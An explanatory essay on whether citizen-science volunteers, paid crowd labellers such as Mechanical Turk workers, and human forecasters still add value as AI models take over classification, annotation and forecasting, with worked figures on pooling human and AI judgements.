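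The volunteers weren't necessarily worse judges, because the networks had already removed many of the easy non-lenses, and the volunteers had to be strict when the experts had time for only 0.04% of the 68 million objects. Lines and colleagues estimate that the search found 81% of the sure lenses, but only 43% of the sure and probable ones together. Better networks and volunteers could have found more of them, but the experts wouldn't have had time to grade them all. Lines and colleagues expect that later searches will have to automate the experts' stage, so the human step that takes the most skill may be automated next.

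Volunteers have plenty to do in the meantime. Zooniverse, the website that hosts Galaxy Zoo and many other projects, reached a billion classifications in July 2026 (NASA, 2026). The new tasks are narrower than the original one. *Announcing the Overlap Zoo project!* (Roberts, 2026) invites people to check about 4,200 images, selected from earlier projects, for overlapping galaxies. *Weird Science* (Weston, 2026) describes volunteers reviewing computer-made maps of spiral arms to help train an AI. Others are helping to build the first catalogue of shell galaxies, according to *Who’s who in the Zoo* (Spiers, 2026).

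### Solving, proofreading and observing

Classification is easy to automate because thousands of people have already supplied answers for a model to learn from. Other projects involve harder tasks.

In the early puzzles of Foldit, a computer game that the University of Washington released in 2008, players tried to work out how a protein's chain of amino acids folds. Cooper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2010 that players beat the program Rosetta on five of ten unpublished structures and roughly matched it on three. The following year, players took about three weeks to produce a usable model of a monkey virus enzyme whose structure specialists had failed to solve for more than a decade.

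DeepMind's AlphaFold took over this role. In 2020 it predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind competition about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Foldit's players had already started designing new proteins. In 2019 Koepnick and colleagues made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable proteins. The game later added AlphaFold as a tool for checking designs. But models such as RFdiffusion, which came from the same university as Foldit in 2023, can design proteins too.

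In Eterna, a similar game about RNA, a laboratory made some of the players' designs and told them which had worked, feedback that Foldit's first players lacked. Lee and colleagues reported in 2014 that Eterna's 37,000 players had learned to design molecules on which the existing programs failed. The researchers turned the players' best rules into a program, EteRNABot, which also beat the older programs. By 2024 Eterna's players were contributing to Ribonanza, a collection of measurements on about two million RNA sequences for training neural networks. Like the galaxy classifiers, they had gone from supplying answers to supplying training data, though they still invented the molecules.

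Some volunteers work as proofreaders, correcting an AI's work. In EyeWire, which opened in 2012, an AI traces neurons through microscope images and players add the pieces it has missed. Some EyeWire players later helped with FlyWire, which in 2024 published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. An AI drew the first version, and scientists and volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting it. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons, so correcting a map of it with the same effort per neuron would take more than 16,000 person-years. No project could recruit enough people for that, and researchers are automating the corrections too. NEURD, a program published in 2025, finds and removes many of the places where the first AI has wrongly joined two neurons.

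Stall Catchers is a good check on Pietro Michelucci's proposal to give people the steps a computer can't do, because his own Human Computation Institute runs it. Players watch short clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and mark the vessels where blood has stopped flowing, for research on Alzheimer's disease. In 2020 the institute and its partners held a competition to build models that could do this. The institute later let AI players into the game and counted their answers alongside people's. This is close to the plan for the flood model in UpRiver. Within about five years, computers could partly do a step that they couldn't do before.

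Wildlife projects still need people to go out and record what they find. Birdwatchers have sent their sightings to eBird since 2002, and the total passed a billion in 2021. Users of iNaturalist, which covers all living things, had uploaded more than 200 million observations by 2024. Models now do much of the identification. iNaturalist has suggested species from photographs since 2017, and the Merlin app, from the same Cornell laboratory as eBird, recognises birdsong.

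Like the caretakers with their boilers, these observers supply information that a better model can't replace until sensors become cheap enough. Automatic cameras and microphones can already monitor a nature reserve day and night, and they miss less than a weekly visitor does. Putting them everywhere that people go for walks would cost far more. Solvers lack this advantage because a computer can work on the same puzzle, and proofreaders have less to do each time the machine's first draft improves.

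### Noticing the unexpected

Many astronomers think people will stay useful longest for spotting things nobody was looking for. Pearson and colleagues list this as an advantage of volunteers, and Galaxy Zoo has two famous examples.

In 2007 a Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, asked the astronomers about a strange blue smudge beside a galaxy. Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object") was an enormous cloud of gas, glowing because of radiation from around a black hole, although that radiation had since faded. Other volunteers began collecting small, round, green objects on the project's forum. These Green Peas were a little-known type of compact galaxy that forms stars extremely fast. Once the volunteers had pointed them out, Cardamone and colleagues found 251 by searching the survey's database by colour, which a computer could have done earlier if anyone had known to look for them.

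Both discoveries depended on volunteers seeing nearly everything. If Euclid's 100 million galaxies include one Voorwerp, and volunteers saw a random sample of 114,000, the chance that any of them saw it is about one in 880. *SNAD* (2026) concludes that finding new phenomena by luck is increasingly unlikely, and that machine learning is now unavoidable. People may be as good as ever at noticing odd things, but a machine has to select the pictures they see.

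Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU asks volunteers to identify sources in images from an Australian radio telescope survey, which should find about 4 million sources with visible structure. Tang and Vardoulaki (2025), in *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, calculate that volunteers would need about 157 years to identify them all at the pace of an earlier project. The astronomers therefore estimate each image's complexity from how poorly it compresses, and show volunteers the complex ones. Software handles images that compress well, such as a single round dot.

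*Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (Vardoulaki, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from more than 2,500 volunteers and 97,000 classifications. It says that people and AI together identify complex shapes better than automated software alone, and that volunteers are particularly good at recognising rare or ambiguous sources. It gives no figures for either claim and leaves the details to a later paper. If confirmed, these claims would show that volunteers add something to today's software, but not that they would add anything to a better model trained on their answers.

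Anomaly detection, the automatic search for unusual objects, competes with people more directly. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that it generally has to work without labels, since nobody can label a kind of object that has never been seen. A typical program converts each image into a list of numbers and looks for images whose numbers are far from those of all the others. Many of these images show camera faults or satellite trails, so a person usually checks the highest-ranked ones and may tell the program which oddities deserve more attention.

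*The Dawes Review 13* (Murphy and Kaplan, 2025) reports that one detector recovered, "with some success", outliers that volunteers had found. In a test of this kind, Andersson and colleagues (2025) used a program to look for radio sources that change in brightness. More than half of those that volunteers had found were in the 10% of the data that the program rated most unusual. When people labelled 2% of the data to guide it, the share it recovered rose by up to 20 percentage points. The program would still have missed a good number of the volunteers' discoveries.

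However, the comparison favours people because it scored programs against the volunteers' own discoveries, so a program could get no credit for finding something the volunteers had overlooked. Machines do find overlooked objects. O'Ryan and Gómez, of the European Space Agency, used an AI tool to search almost 100 million image cutouts from the Hubble telescope's archive in two and a half days. They checked its suggestions themselves and identified more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of which were new to the scientific literature. Walmsley and colleagues also used Zoobot to find some groups of several merging galaxies, which nobody had asked volunteers to label. They did this by searching for galaxies with features that were unlikely to be spiral arms.

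A fair test would hide several kinds of strange object in a large set of ordinary images and have volunteers and a detector search the same set, with no information about the objects in advance. Machines seem to have taken over the searching simply because there are too many images for people to look through. People still decide which of the flagged objects are interesting, but two astronomers were enough to do this for the Hubble archive.

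### Projects with more than one purpose

Many citizen science projects aim to teach people about science and let them take part in it, as well as to produce data. A project could succeed at teaching and involving people even if a model could do the work faster. Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU supports an education programme and offers its pages in several languages, including Greek, Chinese and Urdu. Zooniverse's *Neuro-inclusive Digital Citizen Science* (2026) announces a framework for making citizen science websites more accessible to neurodivergent people, which suggests that Zooniverse values participation as well as labels.

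This is a good reason to keep the projects going, but it doesn't make the volunteers necessary to the result. It may also depend on their work being useful. In a survey of about 11,000 Galaxy Zoo volunteers, published by Raddick and colleagues in 2013, about 40% chose contributing to research as their main motive, more than chose any other. These people might not stay if the astronomers no longer needed their answers.

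Volunteers already have mixed feelings about working with AI. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) reports that nearly a third of Zooniverse projects now use machine learning. In a survey with more than 1,400 responses, volunteers' main worry was that AI would make the data worse. Attitudes in another survey ranged from excitement to mistrust. Zooniverse concluded that people should be able to choose whether to join projects that use AI. People who label data for a living may have less choice than volunteers, who can leave whenever a project stops being worth their time.

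## Paid crowd work: when human answers train their own replacement

For nearly 21 years, companies and researchers could use the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to pay strangers a few cents each for small jobs that computers couldn't do. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026. Many of the jobs involved labelling examples to train AI systems. This work helped make the workers easier to replace, because AI systems can now do much of the labelling themselves.

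### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon named Mechanical Turk after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a chess master hidden inside. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) describes how the site matched workers with "Human Intelligence Tasks", such as labelling a photograph, transcribing a recording or answering a survey. Customers, known as requesters, paid only after accepting the work. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though nobody outside the company knows how many were active at the end.

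Workers earned a piece rate, so their hourly pay depended on how fast they worked and how long they spent looking for tasks. In 2018 Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% of the workers made more than the US federal minimum of $7.25. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, rejects the idea that people simply chose to accept such low pay. She began working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home and few other employers offered remote jobs.

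One stranger's answer isn't very reliable, so requesters often gave the same item to several workers and took the majority answer. They also mixed in questions whose answers they already knew, to catch workers who were guessing. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. The requester pays three or five times as much, and the improvement is much smaller if workers tend to make the same mistakes.

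### reCAPTCHA and the house numbers

The same methods also worked with unpaid people. reCAPTCHA, the box in which web users typed distorted words to prove they were human, combined known answers and voting. According to *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008), two text-reading programs processed each scanned page. If their readings of a word differed, or if the word wasn't in the dictionary, the system showed it to a web user beside a control word with a known answer. Anyone who typed the control word correctly was probably human, so their reading of the other word counted as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people were enough for about two-thirds of the words.

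On 50 old *New York Times* articles totaling 24,080 words, the system made 216 errors, compared with 189 by professional transcribers and 3,976 by standard software. Web users deciphered more than 440 million words in the first year. By the end of that year, they were deciphering four million a day, which would otherwise have taken more than 1,500 full-time typists.

Von Ahn and his colleagues noticed that any program able to defeat the test would also be better at reading old books. The test could therefore stay secure only as long as reading the books required people. Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009 and announced the purchase under the title *Teaching computers to read*. According to the announcement, as quoted in eWeek's *Google Buys ReCAPTCHA to Improve Security and Book Scanning*, "crowds teach computers to read the scanned text" by typing the words.

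In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained a network on millions of reCAPTCHA images, and it read the hardest category correctly 99.8% of the time. According to The Next Web's *Meet Google’s ambitious new CAPTCHA* (2014), Google reasoned that other people could build such a program. In *Are you a robot?* (2014), Vinay Shet, one of the network's designers, announced a replacement that would start by asking people whether they were robots instead of making them read distorted text.

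reCAPTCHA is the most famous case of people training their replacement, but one link in the story is uncertain. Goodfellow and colleagues don't say that they trained the network on users' answers. A computer had distorted the words in their puzzles, so Google may have had the correct readings anyway.

Their paper also has a better-documented case, in which Google employed operators to type in the house numbers they saw in Street View photographs, for use in its maps. Goodfellow and colleagues reused tens of millions of these records to train a network. On 89% of the images, the network matched the operators' accuracy of about 98%, and Google could leave out the other 11% or send them to people. The network could read every house number photographed in France in less than an hour. Goodfellow and colleagues thank a team in India for the labelling, "without whom this research would not have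 been possible".

### Contributions that run out and contributions that don't

The operators made what could be called a *one-time contribution*, one that a company can record once and then copy. A *renewable contribution* is one that people have to keep making because the facts or people's wishes change.

Workers' contribution to a task is one-time if they could all stop today and the company's system would still work just as well in a year using only their past answers. If the system would slowly get worse without them, their contribution is ongoing.

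A contribution isn't renewable just because the facts it records keep changing. Builders put up new houses every year, so a map of house numbers goes out of date. But a car with a camera can photograph the new houses, and the network can already read their numbers. The operators would have stayed useful only if they had been the source of the map's new numbers.

### ChatGPT against the crowd

By 2023 requesters could compare crowd workers with a model that hadn't been trained for their task. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made this comparison in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, using 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly from a previous study of content moderation (removing or flagging posts that break a site's rules). The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what topic it covered, and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution.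 Three political science students had labelled the texts, and the researchers treated a label as correct when two students agreed on it.

ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and American workers on Mechanical Turk with good approval records then labelled the tweets using the students' instructions. Two workers labelled each tweet. ChatGPT was more accurate on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's. These results make it hard to see the workers as a necessary part of the process.

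Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. But two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than like two people, and a model can be consistently wrong. On one set of tweets from 2023, ChatGPT chose correctly between "relevant" and "irrelevant" only 59% of the time. ChatGPT also could not score higher than the students, because their answers were the standard. The same limit applied to Zoobot, which was judged against the answers of the volunteers who classified galaxies.

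Other comparisons from that year gave similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task and matched them on two. In another, even freely available models did better than workers on Mechanical Turk.

### Workers who used the models

The workers could use ChatGPT too, and being paid per task gave them a good reason to. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written before it existed, and also recorded what the workers typed and pasted. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. This estimate comes from only 46 summaries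 by 44 workers, on a task that suits a language model unusually well, though news reports often repeat the higher figure as if it described the whole site.

In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) similarly estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, had used a model for the same sort of summary. They then tested ways to prevent this with another 720 people. When they directly asked people not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy the text, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9%.

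The model-written summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the important keywords compared with 31% in the human ones. Someone who only wanted good summaries could object only that buying them directly from the model would have been cheaper. But the original version of this task was an experiment on how information gets lost when people pass it on, and model-written summaries are useless for studying that.

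The model-written summaries were also much more alike, which is a problem when requesters rely on majority votes. Suppose a third of workers paste each question into the same model and get the same answer. In about a quarter of groups of three, at least two workers will have used the model, so the majority answer will be the model's. The requester will have paid for three human judgements, and the agreement between workers will make the model's answer look reliable.

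### Where human labels still did better

In more recent comparisons, people still did better than models on some tasks, although those models are now well behind the best. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) compared people with several models at sorting 1,500 videos by whether advertisers would want to appear beside them. People scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. People also cost more than thirty times as much as the cheapest models. An advertiser might pay that much to avoid a scandal, but probably only for videos on which the model's answer is uncertain.

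Small labelling errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about a third of the conclusions differed from those that the human labels supported. A model that mislabels one political party's tweets slightly more often than another's can make the parties appear to differ when they don't, and labelling more tweets won't correct this.

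Researchers can guard against this by having people label a sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes leaving out one human annotator at a time and checking whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. If the model usually does at least as well, a researcher can justify using it for the rest of the data. Some models passed on some tasks. People remain useful as a check, but the check takes a few hundred labels, where having people label all the data might have taken a hundred thousand.

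### From cents per label to dollars per hour

Mechanical Turk may have closed for reasons other than AI. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, and its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the site has closed permanently. The company's only explanation was that it had carried out an assessment. The Next Web reports that Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, attributed the closure to years of declining investment by Amazon and to workers moving to competitors. The market for training data had meanwhile grown, with buyers paying for selected workers and experts instead of anyone with a web browser.

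Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies human-made data to AI developers, had taken in more than $1 billion the year before, and that its rival Scale AI had taken in $870 million. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, was valued at $10 billion in October 2025. News reports at the time said it was paying about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That comes to about 17,600 hours of work a day, or 35 minutes per contractor, so for most of them it must be occasional work.

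Pay varies widely with the kind of knowledge involved. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to build a filter for ChatGPT. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build the kind of financial models junior bankers make. Business Insider reported that in September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold.

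An expert on such a project might write a realistic task from their own work, a good answer to it, and a *rubric*, which is a list of things an answer should contain, with points for each. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the patient when to call an ambulance. The expert may also correct a model's answers.

For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 rubric items for marking a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1 then marked the answers using these items, and agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI can now mark every future model's answers in these conversations without asking a doctor again.

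The doctors also tried to improve the models' own answers. Their versions scored higher than the originals from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but no higher than those from its April 2025 models. GPT-4.1 did this marking too, so the scores may not reflect improvements that weren't in the rubric. If the result is right, doctors' corrections stopped improving the models' answers on this task within about seven months.

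### Five tasks

The table sorts five common kinds of paid data work by whether a company could keep using the old answers.

| Task | Kind of contribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image tags | One-time | A dog in a photograph will still be a dog next year |
| Transcription | One-time | Letters and speech sounds change very slowly, and a model can pick up new words from ordinary text |
| Content moderation | Partly renewable | Users invent new code words, and sites change their rules |
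| Preference ratings | Partly renewable | Most people's basic preferences are stable, but fashions and individual wishes change |
| Expert grading | Mostly one-time | A rubric can mark any number of answers until the law or medical guidance behind it changes |

Image labelling is the clearest example. Around 49,000 workers on Mechanical Turk helped sort the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images that researchers finished assembling around 2010. Researchers kept training programs on the same labels for years, and the programs improved. By 2015 the best program made fewer errors on ImageNet's standard test than a researcher who had practised for it.

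Content moderation is the hardest kind of crowd work to classify. A model can learn to recognise threats from old examples, but people can only label new code words after they appear. A site's rules also depend on what its owners, users and governments will tolerate, which may change after an election or a scandal. Moderation therefore continues to need new information from people. However, older models needed thousands of new examples to learn a changed rule, whereas a modern one can follow a rewritten instruction with a few examples, so a small policy team could supply what is needed.

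In preference rating, a person compares two answers from a model and picks the better one. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes this kind of scoring as a key way models improve. AI seems able to do much of this work. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google started with a model that had learned to summarise from example summaries. People preferred a version trained further on human ratings over the original 73% of the time, and a version trained further on an AI's ratings 71% of the time. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues got better results by sending some comparisons to people and the rest to an AI than by relying on either alone, so human ratings still added something but were needed for only some of the comparisons.

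### A ladder or a lasting demand

People who expect the demand for human data to last point out that several predictions of its end have already been wrong. Each time a model learns one kind of task, developers want it to learn a harder one, and they pay more for the people who can teach it. They also need people to write new test questions, because once questions are public, later models may have seen the answers in training.

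The same history is also consistent with developers eventually running out of people to hire. They moved from house numbers to political tweets and then to financial models, each time leaving behind the people who could do only the easier work. Each new group was smaller and better paid, so spending could rise even as fewer people qualified. Once an AI model matches the best specialists in a field, developers have no one better to hire. AI models can write and check many exam questions themselves, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often mark the answers.

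Revenue can't show whether developers need human answers continually or only once, because the market would grow in either case until they ran out of harder tasks. A better test is whether they keep paying for the *same* task. If they are still buying answers to ordinary medical questions three years after they began, something about those answers needs renewing, but if they have moved on to rarer diseases, the earlier answers were a one-time contribution. The dismissals at xAI and the doctors' seven months both suggest that developers move on to harder tasks, though two cases from 2025 are thin evidence for a whole industry.

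The renewable part should last longer, but it won't necessarily provide paid work. Somebody has to tell an AI that they now want shorter answers or that a new slang word is an insult. Users already do this without pay whenever they rephrase a request, correct a reply or report a post, just as reCAPTCHA's users transcribed books while trying to log in.

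## Pooled judgement: forecasting crowds and AI forecasters

An AI developer can't buy old answers to a question about next month's inflation, so forecasters can't train their replacements as directly as crowd workers did. Forecasting is also a fair test of people against AI, because both can answer the same question on the same day, neither can look up the answer, and the outcome eventually shows who was closer. Researchers can also average the two forecasts afterwards and check whether the average beat the AI alone, although many don't.

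### Scoring and pooling

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. Forecasters get worse scores on average if they exaggerate their confidence. When the chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average, while one who says 100% will score 0.20.

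There are several ways to combine forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the median of its users' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and gives recent forecasts more weight. A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can buy. Researchers can also train a program on past questions to learn how much weight to give each forecaster. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with 15 language models, and the combined forecasts were more accurate than those of any single model. Prices on Manifold, a play-money market, were still much more accurate than the combined forecasts, though the models had to answer without searching the web.

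Averaging forecasts works because errors in different directions cancel out. Suppose 100 forecasters each typically miss the true probability by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average typically misses by only 2 points. If the errors of each pair of forecasters have a correlation of 0.25, the average misses by about 10 points, and adding another thousand forecasters would hardly help.

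### How AI caught up

In late 2023, pooled forecasts from language models were roughly as accurate as those of a human crowd. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, gave twelve models 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human participants. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20 for the models and 0.19 for the humans (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so including weaker models may have made the pooled forecasts less accurate.

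The same researchers also found that human forecasts improved GPT-4's. With a different prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.17 by itself, 0.14 after it saw the human median, and 0.13 when the researchers simply averaged its forecasts with the people's. The average may not have beaten the people alone, because the human forecasts in this part were made later and were better than the ones that scored 0.19.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from November 2023 in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on New Year's Eve. People who could consult GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24% to 28% smaller than those of people who had a weaker model instructed not to forecast. Surprisingly, an assistant instructed to be overconfident helped about as much as a careful one, mainly because of a confusing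 question about Bitcoin. The experiment shows augmentation, but it can't show synergy, because the researchers collected GPT-4 Turbo's own forecasts without scoring them alongside the participants'. They warned that if forecasting develops as chess did, the human contribution will be temporary.

Metaculus has since run tournaments between AI systems, or bots, and ten of its expert human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. It picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, and pools each team's forecasts. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

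| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as big as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The published comparisons are between Pros and bots, with no mixed team. Metaculus has both sets of forecasts for the same questions, so it could fairly easily check whether adding the Pros' forecasts to the bots' would have improved on the bots alone.

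ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters still led on the platform questions in April 2026, scoring 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI (higher is better). By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and one of Cassi AI's systems ranked above them on the platform questions.

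Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on the platform questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. An AI that starts from the price is already using traders' pooled judgement, so its score on these questions doesn't show what it could do without people.

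Open contests also suggest that the best AI systems have caught up. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought language models were close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't compete with them. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

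Superforecasters can still beat a market. On the eve of the November 2026 US elections, they scored 0.086 on 16 Senate races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). But one correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of that lead, because they had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. The comparison also didn't include an AI.

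### When a weaker forecaster deserves any weight

If AI keeps improving, people will become the weaker forecasters, but combining their forecasts with AI forecasts can still help if the two make different errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more to a pool than a stronger one that repeats what the pool already has.

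Let *h* be the typical size of people's errors, *a* the typical size of the AI's, and *r* the correlation between them. If neither is biased and people get a share *w* of the weight, the variance of the combined error is

*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*

and the value of *w* that makes it smallest is

*w* = (*a*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*)

The denominator of this fraction is positive unless people and the AI always make identical errors, so the best weight on people is positive only if *r* is less than *a*/*h*. The table applies this to people whose errors are one and a half times the size of the AI's (*a* = 1, *h* = 1.5).

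| Error correlation *r* | Best weight on people | Error variance with the best weight, compared with AI alone | Error variance with a simple average, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% lower | 19% lower |
| 0.25 | 25% | 16% lower | the same |
| 0.5 | 14% | under 4% lower | 19% higher |
| 0.67 | none | the same | 31% higher |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for people is about a seventh, and including them improves the result only slightly. Giving them half the weight produces a worse result than leaving them out.

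When people and AI are equally accurate, any correlation below 1 meets the condition. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging two equally good forecasters cuts the error variance by 25%, so a team of Pros and bots would probably have beaten either team in summer 2026. But if the AI's errors shrink to two-thirds the size of people's and the correlation stays at 0.5, the gain drops to under 4%.

A formula has some advantages over a person, who made the final decision in most of the human-AI experiments in the 2024 review. It can't stubbornly overrule the AI, and it can avoid correlation neglect by estimating the correlation from past questions, if there are enough of them to estimate it well.

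### Mixtures against the AI alone

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, compares combined human and AI forecasts with AI forecasts alone on a business task. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs predicted which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the final result. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Combining their predictions gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone.

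Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap". They combined the rankings in simple ways that give a weak forecaster too much influence. But a rough calculation from their figures suggests that even the best weighting would have added almost nothing, because the investor's ranking was too similar to Gemini's. Combining Gemini with another strong model gave 0.77, but with only 30 projects, that gain could be due to chance.

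In two other tests, a market forecast better than the AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that scored 0.126 on questions from busy markets, where the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). A mixture of the two forecasts beat both. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models scored 0.219 and the market 0.176. Weighting them equally produced 0.189, and giving the models only a fifth of the weight produced 0.179, so adding the models made the market's forecast slightly worse.

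The weighting condition can explain the different results. An error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so its typical size is the square root of the Brier score. In *ForecastGym*, the models deserved weight only if their errors had a correlation with the market's below about 0.90, and the published scores imply a correlation of about 0.92. The limit for *AIA Forecaster* was about 0.94, and its errors must have been different enough to stay below it. These correlations are high because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. A small difference in how similar the errors are can decide whether a weaker forecaster is useful, and this will also apply to people once they are the weaker forecasters.

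### What makes errors more or less alike

People who consult the same AI take on some of its error, so their own errors become more alike. In the crowd of 100 from earlier, members typically miss by 20 points, but their average misses by only 2. Suppose they all see the same AI forecast, which typically misses by 10 points, and move halfway towards it. Each person now misses by about 11 points instead of 20, but their average misses by about 5 instead of 2, because they all share part of the AI's error and averaging can't remove it.

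Real crowds have less to lose, since their members already read the same news. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent loss of accuracy in the median forecasts of people who had used GPT-4 Turbo. But their test had only six questions, and the result changed when they left out the question about Bitcoin. The risk is probably greater now that AI forecasts are better, because people have more reason to copy them. A platform could reduce it by collecting people's forecasts before they consult an AI, but this would be hard to enforce on a public website.

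Money can encourage people to disagree. Someone who copies the median on a forecasting site will usually get a decent score, but a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to trade. Traders profit by knowing something that the price doesn't yet reflect. This incentive works less well if many traders use the same model, since their trades will push the price towards that model's forecast.

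Local knowledge and private information lower the correlation most reliably. An engineer who knows that a factory is behind schedule can forecast its output better than an AI that has read only the company's announcements. Public tests tend to leave out questions that depend on such knowledge. Douven, for example, excluded questions that depended on inside information or were about particular individuals, including whether one Manifold user would smoke cannabis before 2026. That user could presumably have forecast the answer better than any of the models. Forecasting tournaments therefore provide little evidence about people who know something that isn't public, though such people could tell the AI what they know.

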